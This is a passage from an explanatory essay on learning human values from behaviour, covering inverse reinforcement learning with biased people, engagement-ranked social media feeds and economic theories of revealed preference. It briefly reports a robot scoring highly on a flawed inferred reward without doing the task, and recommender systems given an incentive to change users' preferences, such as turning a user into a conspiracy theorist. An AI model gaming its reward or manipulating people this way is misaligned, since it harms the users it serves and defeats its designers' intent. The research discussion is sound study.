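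For each kind of person, the machine had 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. It used these to learn how the person planned, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In another version, it was given none of the rewards. It first learned to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusted its model of the person's planning and its estimates of the rewards together. Both versions assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different areas of life.

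To score an inferred reward function, they measured how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the most it could have earned. These are the averages over all 12 kinds of people:

| What the machine assumed or knew | True reward earned |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
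| No rewards, but the planner starts out rational | 86.4% |
| No rewards, and nothing ties the planner to rationality | About 0% |

Learning a bias was therefore better than assuming the wrong one, but only if something outside the demonstrations linked behaviour to reward. Just starting with a rational planner worked nearly as well as knowing thousands of reward functions, because most of the simulated people were fairly close to rational.

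The network in the last row was also the most accurate predictor of behaviour for each of the 12 kinds of people. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and had each system predict the person's next move, this network was correct about 69% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the one that had learned from known rewards. Anyone choosing the system that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one whose reward function was useless.

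Learning the planner also introduced errors, because a neural network only approximates planning and its mistakes affect the inferred rewards. Shah and colleagues measured this by replacing the network with an exact calculation of how a rational person would plan. When the person was rational, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, but the network that had learned from known rewards recovered only 86.9%. One reason may be that the network updated its estimates only ten times, and each update passes information about a reward mainly to neighbouring squares. In a grid 14 squares wide, it may have had trouble taking distant rewards into account.

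Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results suggest that it depends on how noisy people are:

| Simulated people | Exact planner that assumes rationality | Planner learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, without noise | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| Biased, without noise | 95.3% | 86.5% |
| Rational, with noise | 8.7% | 91.4% |
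| Biased, with noise | 56.0% | 92.7% |

The exact planner did well with biased people as long as they made no random errors, perhaps because most of them still reached the best square in the end. When people did make random errors, it often failed completely. Real people make such errors, so the learned planner seems the better choice, despite its flaws.

All the people in this experiment were simulated and wanted only to reach certain squares. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can learn a consistent bias when it has the right help, but it can't show that real people's biases are consistent enough to learn in this way.

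### Learning from people whose goals are known

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoided the loss from approximate planning by training a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. The network receives recordings of a person doing a task, along with a description of a situation, and predicts how rewarding that situation is for the person. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the method came close to the maximum score for all 12 kinds of people.

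It also worked on much stranger behaviour. In one test, a simulated robot arm only gestured towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot given the true reward. Three imitation methods got the object no closer to the goal, because they copied an arm that never moved anything. Schwarzer and colleagues also used demonstrators who consistently headed for the wrong place. The network learned to reverse this error as long as it was consistent enough.

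To do this, the network needed a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations whose true reward the researchers supplied, or 12.8 million labels in total. In a hard version of the object-moving task, the robot got 78% of the way to the goal with this much data, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labels for each. When the labels missed situations the robot later reached, the inferred reward was sometimes wrong there, and the robot could score highly on it without doing the task.

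Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a powerful enough network, their method gives the best possible estimate from the observed behaviour. That estimate may still be wrong about an individual. Suppose that among customers who take cake on 70% of days, 60% prefer cake by 1 unit and 40% are tempted by it but really prefer fruit by 1 unit. The network would estimate that each of these customers prefers cake by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units. A machine using this estimate would bring cake to all of them, including the 40% who prefer fruit.

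The estimate also depends on who was in the training data. If most of the cake-eaters in a canteen were giving in to temptation, the same network would still recommend cake. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the same kinds of behaviour, in the same proportions, during training and use.

Their labels came from simulators, and they describe getting labels from other sources as an important open problem. Researchers can tell real participants what to aim for and pay them for achieving it, as Ho and colleagues did with their coloured tiles. This produces behaviour with a known goal, but it isn't passive observation.

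In some existing records, people's goals are already known. Chess players nearly always want to win, so a machine could learn a lot about human error from old games. But these records cover activities with clear rules and a score. People may make different mistakes when they choose a career or a dessert, and chess games contain very little evidence about temptation.

A machine that knows roughly how well people do can sometimes manage without knowing exactly what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines records from several imperfect people. For each person, somebody declares an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The machine then keeps only the reward functions consistent with every limit. For example, if a customer always takes cake and their declared limit is 0.1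 per lunch, the machine can discard any reward function under which fruit is better by more than 0.1. Adding more people can only reduce the number of possibilities. Kim and colleagues prove that records from the right combination of people can be enough to recover the reward functions of an ideal demonstrator, even if none of those people is close to ideal.

However, the limits can't come from the behaviour itself. If the customer actually loses 0.65 per lunch through temptation, a declared limit of 0.1 excludes the true value, and observing more people won't correct the error. A limit of 1 would allow the true value but rule out very little.

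Even a machine that knows someone is generally competent may not know what they were paying attention to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers demonstrators who attend to some features of a task more than others. If a person carries a cup at inconsistent distances from a laptop, they may not care about the laptop, or they may not have been thinking about it. A robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone, because the distances would look random either way. The proposed robot therefore explains in words what it thinks the person wants, and uses this explanation to prompt them for new demonstrations covering whatever it was unsure about.

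### A biased user in one world, an unbiased user in another

Shah and colleagues avoided the impossibility result by assuming that people plan fairly well. This assumption doesn't help if a person plans well but misperceives the results of their actions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of bias in *From Observation to Intervention* and proved that, in the simplest case, no amount of observing people's choices can reveal it.

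Imagine a student who repeatedly chooses between two ways of studying. Testing themselves works in 90% of sessions, and rereading their notes works in 40%. After each session the student decides whether it went well and updates their opinion of that method. This judgement can be wrong in two ways. A session that worked feels successful with probability u, and one that failed feels successful with probability v. If a method really works with probability μ, the student will feel that it works with probability

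ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

A student with u = 0.8 and v = 0.2 misjudges a fifth of sessions. Self-testing will feel successful 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and rereading 44% of the time, so the student will still tend to settle on self-testing, the better method.

A student with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8 usually feels bad about the sessions that taught them something and good about those that didn't, perhaps because learning feels like a struggle. For this student, testing themselves feels successful only 26% of the time, compared with 56% for rereading, so they will tend to settle on rereading even though it is the worse method.

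A second, hypothetical student judges every session correctly, but for this student testing works 26% of the time and rereading 56%. Biechy and colleagues proved that this student and the biased one will make the same choices with the same probabilities. Their proof follows the students one choice at a time. Both start with the same opinions and choose in the same way, so their first choices have the same probabilities. Whichever method they choose is as likely to feel successful to one student as to the other. They therefore update their opinions in the same way, so their second choices also have the same probabilities, and so on for every later choice.

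In the model, each person follows *Thompson sampling*, a good strategy for choosing between options with uncertain success rates. The person imagines a plausible success rate for each option, based on their experience, and picks the option with the highest rate. A machine could know this rule exactly and still be unable to tell the students apart. Assuming that people are nearly rational doesn't help either, because both students respond sensibly to what they perceive.

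A machine should encourage the biased student to try testing themselves again, but leave the unbiased student alone. If it initially assigns a 50% probability to a given student being biased, it will still assign 50% after a million sessions.

Biechy and colleagues checked the proof with simulations of six combinations of biases and success rates, including one in which the bias reversed the order. Several methods of classifying the users from their choices were right about half the time, the same as guessing. They also gave records of the choices to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and asked which users were biased. Its balanced accuracy, which counts biased and unbiased users equally, ranged from 0.488 to 0.507. A larger model would do no better, because the choices contain no information about which kind of user made them.

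The proof assumes that the machine sees only choices. But in a simulation, an observer that also saw the real results learned to tell the two kinds of user apart. A machine with access to the student's exam results might discover that rereading wasn't working, although records often don't include such results.

The machine must also be uncertain about the person's environment. If we knew that testing yourself works better for everyone, a student who kept rereading would seem biased. Biechy and colleagues suggest that records of many people in the same environment might reveal what the environment is like, and then which people are biased. This could help a machine with millions of users. But this approach has to assume that the environment is the same for all of them, and a study method may work well for one student and badly for another. If the methods' success rates can vary from person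 to person without restriction, the records of a biased population can look exactly like those of an unbiased one.

### Making things fail on purpose

u and v stay the same whatever the student believes, but *confirmation bias* makes people more likely to dismiss bad news the more confident they already are. In one version that Biechy and colleagues simulated, someone who thinks an option works half the time recognises 25% of its failures, while someone who thinks it works 90% of the time recognises only 1%.

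Confirmation bias can keep people choosing a worse option. Biechy and colleagues simulated users who chose repeatedly between four options with success rates of 50%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and who started out favouring the first. After 1,000 rounds, users with confirmation bias had 17 times as much regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) as unbiased users. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user kept choosing the first option and grew increasingly certain that it was excellent.

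An experimenter can expose the bias by making the favoured option fail on purpose. Suppose an unbiased user and a user with a very strong confirmation bias both think an option works about 83% of the time, and the experimenter makes it fail 16 times in a row. The unbiased user notices every failure and lowers their estimate to about 23%. The biased user experiences nearly all the failures as successes and raises theirs to about 95%. The unbiased user will probably choose something else next time, while the biased user will almost certainly choose the same option again. In the simulations, that single choice was enough to identify the kind of user with 95% accuracy.

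In a gentler version, the experimenter lets users choose freely and makes the option fail only when they choose it. This took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced an average of only 9.6 forced failures, because they soon gave up on the option. When the bias was weaker, with users who started out noticing about one failure in nine, the gentler version didn't reach this level of accuracy within 600 rounds, while the forced version took about 24.

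Qwen3-4B also did better after these interventions. Its yes-or-no answers were right at most 68% of the time, but its confidence scores were more informative. In the best case, it gave a randomly chosen biased user a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased user 92% of the time.

Forced failures don't expose every bias. Suppose a student sometimes misses their own progress but never imagines progress that isn't there, so v = 0. If an experimenter makes a session fail, this student will correctly see a failure, as an unbiased student would. Biechy and colleagues proved that no sequence of forced failures can distinguish the two students. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two students differently, but which interventions would reliably identify the bias remains an open question.

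Whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias is also an open question. The proof that biased and unbiased users behave identically doesn't apply here, because to a user with this bias, an option seems to work better as their confidence in it grows. An unbiased user wouldn't experience this if success rates were fixed, so the biased user's choices might contain some trace of the difference. Nobody has yet shown that they do, or that a machine could find it in a realistic amount of data.

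The interventions work in the model, but Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using them on the public. They point out that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away, and argue that nobody should fabricate outcomes. They suggest testing people only with their consent, when little is at stake, and showing them real evidence against their beliefs.

The test also assumes that a person who keeps choosing a failing option is misperceiving the results. Biechy and colleagues warn that habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals could affect real choices. A student who kept rereading their notes after 16 bad sessions might know that it wasn't working but enjoy doing it.

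## What has happened where clicks and viewing time were treated as preferences?

Social media companies have run the largest trial so far of inferring what people want from what they do. A *recommender system* is the program that decides which posts or videos a person sees, and in what order. Most of these systems learn from clicks, replies and viewing time, on the assumption that people want more of whatever holds their attention. Preferences inferred from behaviour are called *revealed preferences*, as opposed to *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. Researchers can't observe a real user's reward function directly, but they can compare what a feed chose for people with what those people said they wanted.

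### From clicks to a ranking

The main feed on X, formerly Twitter, is typical. It collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the site. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions.

Companies rarely publish the weights, but some of Twitter's came out in 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* relays a formula that a former Facebook data scientist found in a released file. Part of it was

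score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(retweet) + 27 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author answers)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Those two terms give the photo a score of 0.185. An irritating opinion with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.55, so it ranks well above the photo.

The system learns the probabilities from data and can check them against what users do next, but it can't check the weights this way. A reply may be a thank-you or an insult, and no record of replies shows that one reply expresses as much desire as 54 likes. Somebody at Twitter had to choose that number, so it is a normative assumption if the score is meant to measure what people want.

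The formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Such feedback is much closer to a stated preference. The institute adds that platforms change their weights often, so the 2023 numbers are only a snapshot. X has since released newer code, but researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) call it a redacted version that doesn't help much with auditing.

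### A bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries only to make its users happy but can observe only how much they watch. It compares the platform to the host of a party where you have eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps without really noticing. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl, but can't tell whether you love crisps or are hoping somebody will take them away.

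Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which control the same actions. The impulsive self reacts to the video that has just finished. With probability p, the video appealed to the impulsive self, and the next one starts before the user has thought about whether to keep watching. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*.

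The reflective self gets a value v from each video while it is still interested, and after each video it remains interested with probability q. Every video also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average, a visit then works out as follows:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos that the reflective self wanted. The second covers those the user watched afterwards because they couldn't stop. The reflective self knows this will happen and stays off the platform if the expected benefit is negative.

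With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the videos more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | The user quits | 0 |

A platform that treated viewing time as a preference would see steady improvement down to the fourth row, after which its keenest user would suddenly delete their account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

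Longer visits can also be a good sign. The platform might instead find videos that keep the reflective self interested for longer, raising q from 0.5 to about 0.67 while p stays at 0. Visits would again lengthen from two videos to three, but the benefit would rise from 4 to 6.

More detailed records of visit lengths wouldn't necessarily separate these explanations. For example, a feed where p = 0.5 and q = 0.75 has the same distribution of visit lengths as one where p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, with an average of five videos per visit, because p and q affect visit length in the same way. So p and q can't be identified from visit lengths alone, even though the average benefit is 7 on the first feed and 1 on the second.

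Platforms also run constant experiments called *A/B tests*, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product. A passive observer cannot do this. A test that measures only viewing time can show that a new version made visits longer, but like passive observation, it can't show whether users stayed on impulse or because they thought the time was well spent.

The platform could also gather other evidence. If it asked users how they felt after a visit of ten videos, the average benefit would be about 14.5 on the first feed and −1.5 on the second. It could count how many users come back, since moreish content may lengthen visits while driving some users away. Or it could insert a reminder to take a break, which would make little difference to people who were still interested but would let the others stop watching.

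Viewing time can mislead even when people aren't watching on impulse. Someone with a leaking tap gets more from one good two-minute video than from a ten-part series, even if they choose to watch the whole series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most-watched content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per video.

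Viewing time is a good guide on some platforms. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising viewing time comes close to maximising benefit to users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Moreish content is sometimes also more enjoyable, so a little more moreishness can benefit users before further increases start to harm them.

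All these conclusions depend on treating a person's reflective preferences as their real ones, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. It seems right for the crisps, but someone who concludes after long reflection that they should watch documentaries may be happier on the evenings when they give in and watch comedy.

### What Twitter chose and what its users wanted

YouTube was an early warning about maximising viewing time. According to Quanta Magazine, YouTube recommended ultramarathon videos to users who watched videos about jogging, and political videos led to conspiracy theories. However, later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Before they could blame the ranking, researchers had to separate its effects from people's deliberate choices.

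Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which was published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected, and temporarily hid, the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

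At the time, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It selected tweets whose authors seemed angrier than those of the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets normally vary) overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

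The ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed at giving users what they said they wanted, by 0.06 standard deviations. It also made them a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. But users wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

An advantage of 0.06 over simply showing the latest tweets is tiny for a system that had learned from so much behaviour. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it was clearly better by revealed preference. But it was barely better overall by stated preference, and worse on politics.

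The chronological feed was a demanding baseline because it already reflected people's choices of whom to follow. The comparison covered only one moment for each set of tweets, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues could not measure whether the angrier tweets had lasting effects. They cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting two weeks to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the other side.

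### Ranking by what people say

Platforms know that engagement is an imperfect guide, and several now ask users directly, but they get few answers. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe how Kuaishou keeps the far larger volume of engagement data from outweighing these answers. Part of the ranking model learns only from the questionnaires, and its output is used to adjust the main model, which learns from clicks and viewing time. In live tests, this raised users' satisfaction.

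In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta says it asked randomly chosen Facebook users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Its existing rules for guessing people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when the rules classed a video as a match, users agreed less than half the time.

Meta then trained a small model on the answers, which raised the precision to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding this model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%.

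The small model's inputs included the main system's predictions of what each user would do. The behavioural data therefore contained a good deal of information about people's interests, but the old rules were a poor way to interpret it, and a comparatively small number of answers made a better interpretation possible.

A question can still serve the platform's goals more than the user's. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions on a large social media platform on how well the answers predicted whether someone would return the next day. Asking people how likely they were to come back for more posts like this one raised prediction accuracy from 78% to 83%, while asking whether the video had been worth their time made no significant difference.

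Bakhshi and colleagues, who work at Meta, chose the first question for the ranking. During a 14-day test, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by about 2.6%. Users probably benefited from seeing fewer videos they disliked. The other question asked whether a video was worth the user's time, which is close to what the reflective self would care about, but the answers added almost nothing to predictions of whether users would return the next day. This is a reason for caution about return visits, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest as a clue to whether people benefit.

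How researchers ask people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people either gave an interview about what they wanted to see or filled in a structured specification. People approved of 56% of posts in feeds built from the interviews, compared with 50% in their ordinary feeds. Feeds built from the specifications were not reliably better than the ordinary ones.

*Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a months-long test in the US and Canada of a feed that users could steer by talking to it. The full system made the feed more relevant. When the researchers tested the clickable suggestions alone, clicks on the interface rose by 3.3% but the quality of the feed did not significantly improve, so the extra clicks were not a sign that users were more satisfied.

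### A feed that produces its own evidence

Recommender systems also influence the behaviour they learn from. The same could happen in the canteen if customers prefer fruit to cake by 0.65, but putting a dessert at eye level adds 1.5 to its pull, and each week the manager puts the previous week's bestseller there. If cake starts at eye level, customers choose it 70% of the time, so it stays there. If fruit starts there, they choose it about 90% of the time, so it stays instead. Either way, judging by sales, the manager seems to have understood what people want.

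Preferences stay fixed in that example. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the harder case in which they change. They imagine a user called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one is worth −100 to him, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. Showing him none is worth 0.

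Suppose a system adds up Bob's rewards, judging each video by his preferences when he sees it. The first conspiracy theory video scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Two videos total 0, but ten total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so to maximize the total, the system should convert him to conspiracy theories. The original Bob would object, even if he knew he would come to enjoy the videos.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have an incentive to change their users' state of mind. Each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time, so the system gets more total reward if it can move people into a state in which they click more. This incentive arises even if the designers don't intend it, as long as they reward total clicks and give the system enough time for the change to increase clicks.

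Making the system more short-sighted would remove some of the incentive, since one that looked only one or two videos ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob. But this would also encourage clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead.

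Another option is for the system to learn what Bob wants at the start and keep optimizing for that. This protects him if he initially dislikes conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system will keep him a conspiracy theorist and, if he changes his mind, try to change it back.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to inaction. The two Bobs disagree about conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing.

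The numbers don't show which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome if the same mathematics describes piano lessons instead of conspiracy videos. A child may hate the lessons at first and later love them, and many people would side with the later self. Russell suggests, according to Quanta Magazine, that machines should also learn people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about which ways of changing their minds are acceptable. Clicks on videos are unlikely to reveal much about those.

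These deliberately simple examples show what a system has an incentive to do, not how often real feeds change what people want. But a feed influences its data even if it never changes anyone's mind. People can click only on what it shows them, and they tend to follow accounts it has shown them. Writers and video makers learn what the ranking favours and produce more of it, so even a chronological feed fills up with posts made to suit the algorithm. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this loop between ranking and behaviour and connects it to misinformation and polarisation.

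The logs of a recommender system are therefore not passive observation, because the learner influenced the behaviour it recorded. They are closer to the record of a large experiment in which the learner chose the options, changed them in response to what people did, and usually kept no record of what people would have done without it. A second company that used the logs to learn about human values would not have influenced anyone, but it would still be learning from behaviour that the first company's ranking helped to produce.

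### How far the comparison goes

Platforms wanted to make money as well as find out what people want. Most of their revenue comes from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) points out, so they earn more when people stay longer and see more adverts. An angry feed may therefore be a successful way to make money rather than a failed attempt to infer preferences. Milli and colleagues' results are compatible with both explanations. In the two-selves model, the platform has no profit motive and still harms its users, so removing adverts might not be enough to prevent harm. But the model can't show how much of Twitter's problem came from each cause.

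A value learner could do better than these systems. A weighted sum of clicks and replies includes almost no model of human error. A system that allowed for impulsiveness might learn more from the same logs, and it could also use data that platforms mostly lack, such as what people did after closing the app. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating behaviour as a direct record of preferences, but much weaker evidence against inference that models people's biases, which has its own difficulties.

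Stated preferences are an imperfect standard too. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and Meta had to weight its responses to correct for this. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low response rates to the weekly surveys of a news service built for research, even though the surveys were short. The researchers wanted the surveys partly because many readers only skim the headlines, so a satisfied reader and a bored one can both click on nothing.

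People's answers can also be biased. Milli and colleagues built each person a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The small pool of tweets may partly explain this, since it might have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

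An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may therefore favour their own group on impulse in some areas of life and by considered preference in others.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the less hostile tweet higher when people wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. A two-month field experiment described in Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) compared an engagement ranking and a chronological feed with one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to constructive dialogue. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content,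 and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers favoured constructive dialogue because they judged it worth having, not because they had inferred this from clicks or survey answers.

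## What has to be added to observation?

Before a machine can learn values from behavioural data, people have to add something to it, such as the judgement that a social media feed should favour constructive dialogue. Some additions are assumptions that a researcher builds in, and others are further evidence from the person being observed.

### Which choices should count?

To tell governments whether a policy will make people better off, economists usually look at what people choose. This becomes difficult when the same person chooses differently depending on how the options are presented.

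Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options in a choice from its *ancillary conditions*, features that may affect behaviour but shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of the outcome. In the canteen, cake and fruit are the options, and their positions on the counter are ancillary conditions. Roughly, a person *unambiguously chooses* fruit over cake if they never take cake when fruit is available. A customer who takes cake when it is in front and fruit when both are on the same shelf hasn't unambiguously chosen either, so the method can't rank the two.

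Somebody has to decide which features are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a feature as part of the option if it would stay the same when someone else made the choice. A red car is still red when another person picks it for you, so its colour is part of the option. This test helps with the customer who took cake because they were carrying a full tray and it was easier to reach. If a machine brings dessert to the table, both desserts are equally easy to reach, so the customer's choice at that lunch is no reason to bring cake. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other people may classify features differently.

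Bernheim and Rangel would also discard choices in which the person was wrong about the options. Suppose someone chooses one thing when they hear the options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice they made after hearing the full description is the better guide to what they want. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left before crossing, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made under suspect conditions and contradicts the person's choices under sound ones.

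If eye-tracking glasses showed that the customer never saw the fruit behind the pillar, a machine could ignore that lunch and conclude that the customer prefers fruit. The method rules out the sign-flipped explanation, in which the customer wants the opposite of what they choose, because it assumes that clear-headed choices deserve respect. This assumption is normative, though most people would accept it.

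The method helps less when the customer saw both desserts. Someone may order fruit on Thursday for Friday's lunch, then want cake on Friday. We could ask them which choice should count, but the answer is only useful before Friday's lunch, when they still favour fruit. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer is itself another choice, and that relying on it would have to be justified by a further choice, and so on without end. They prefer to leave such cases unresolved.

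They also prove that when people's choices are close to those of a consistent person, ignoring the inconsistencies gives nearly the right answer. This is reassuring about someone who occasionally picks their second-best option, but not about someone with an addiction, whose choices may be much less consistent.

### Two programs for playing poker

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. They write each possibility as a short program. The first uses the cards to estimate Alice's chance of winning, and calls if it is above 50%. The second uses Bob's behaviour to estimate it, and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call on this hand, but anyone who could read the code would know what Alice wanted.

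This evidence could distinguish between explanations that fit the same policy, but only if we know what the parts of the program mean. Both programs store a number labelled as the probability of winning. If that number in the first program were actually the probability of losing, Alice would be calling when she expected to lose. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so a researcher would have to work out what each one represented.

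People could also label clear examples of mistakes, such as paying more for chocolate after seeing a high random number, and a machine could learn the general pattern from them. This would work if biases resembled one another more than they resembled preferences. But being influenced by a random number doesn't look much like racial prejudice, which can look a lot like an ordinary preference for some people's company. Harder cases like this might therefore need many more labels, and the people providing them may share the prejudice.

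### Does Joe have a preference?

All these methods are meant to find what someone would want if they weren't making a mistake. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that such preferences always exist.

In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would accept for it. Their median answer was $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether you already have the mug, but we can't tell from these answers whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

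Infante and colleagues argue that economists who try to correct such choices assume that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology distorts how the person acts on them. To test this idea, they imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, unlimited intelligence and all available information.

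SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He may still find no correct way to weigh enjoyment against health. If so, he makes no error of reasoning when he follows his inclination to take whichever is in front. Joe's choices may then contain no mistake to correct, and he may have no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Their objection is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who don't claim to uncover anyone's real objectives and are willing to leave choices unranked. *The econ within or the econ above*, a later paper, defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit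 together. But inconsistent attitudes can be made to fit together in more than one way, as Joe could become consistent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit.

A machine can often act without deciding which measure of a person's values to use. If it were shopping for someone who valued a mug at $3.12 by one measure and $7.12 by another, it could buy one for $3 and refuse to pay $8. It would have to choose between the measures only for prices in between. The danger is that a machine will assume a single true value exists, calculate one from the data and act on it confidently.

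### From flu jabs to scorpions

Even a perfect account of people's mistakes would leave out preferences that have never affected a choice. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had to act on this preference. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, shares it, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health, which the cousin presumably values.

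De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Its impact on another outcome is the difference it makes, in the person's view, to the expected value of that outcome.

He applies this to Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, vaccination is worth 4 overall, so she should have it.

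The same calculation works in reverse. Given Miriam's beliefs and how much she dislikes injections, a machine can infer from her getting vaccinated that she rates flu as worse than about −33. It can then predict how she would feel about a new flu drug, or about an epidemic unlike any on record.

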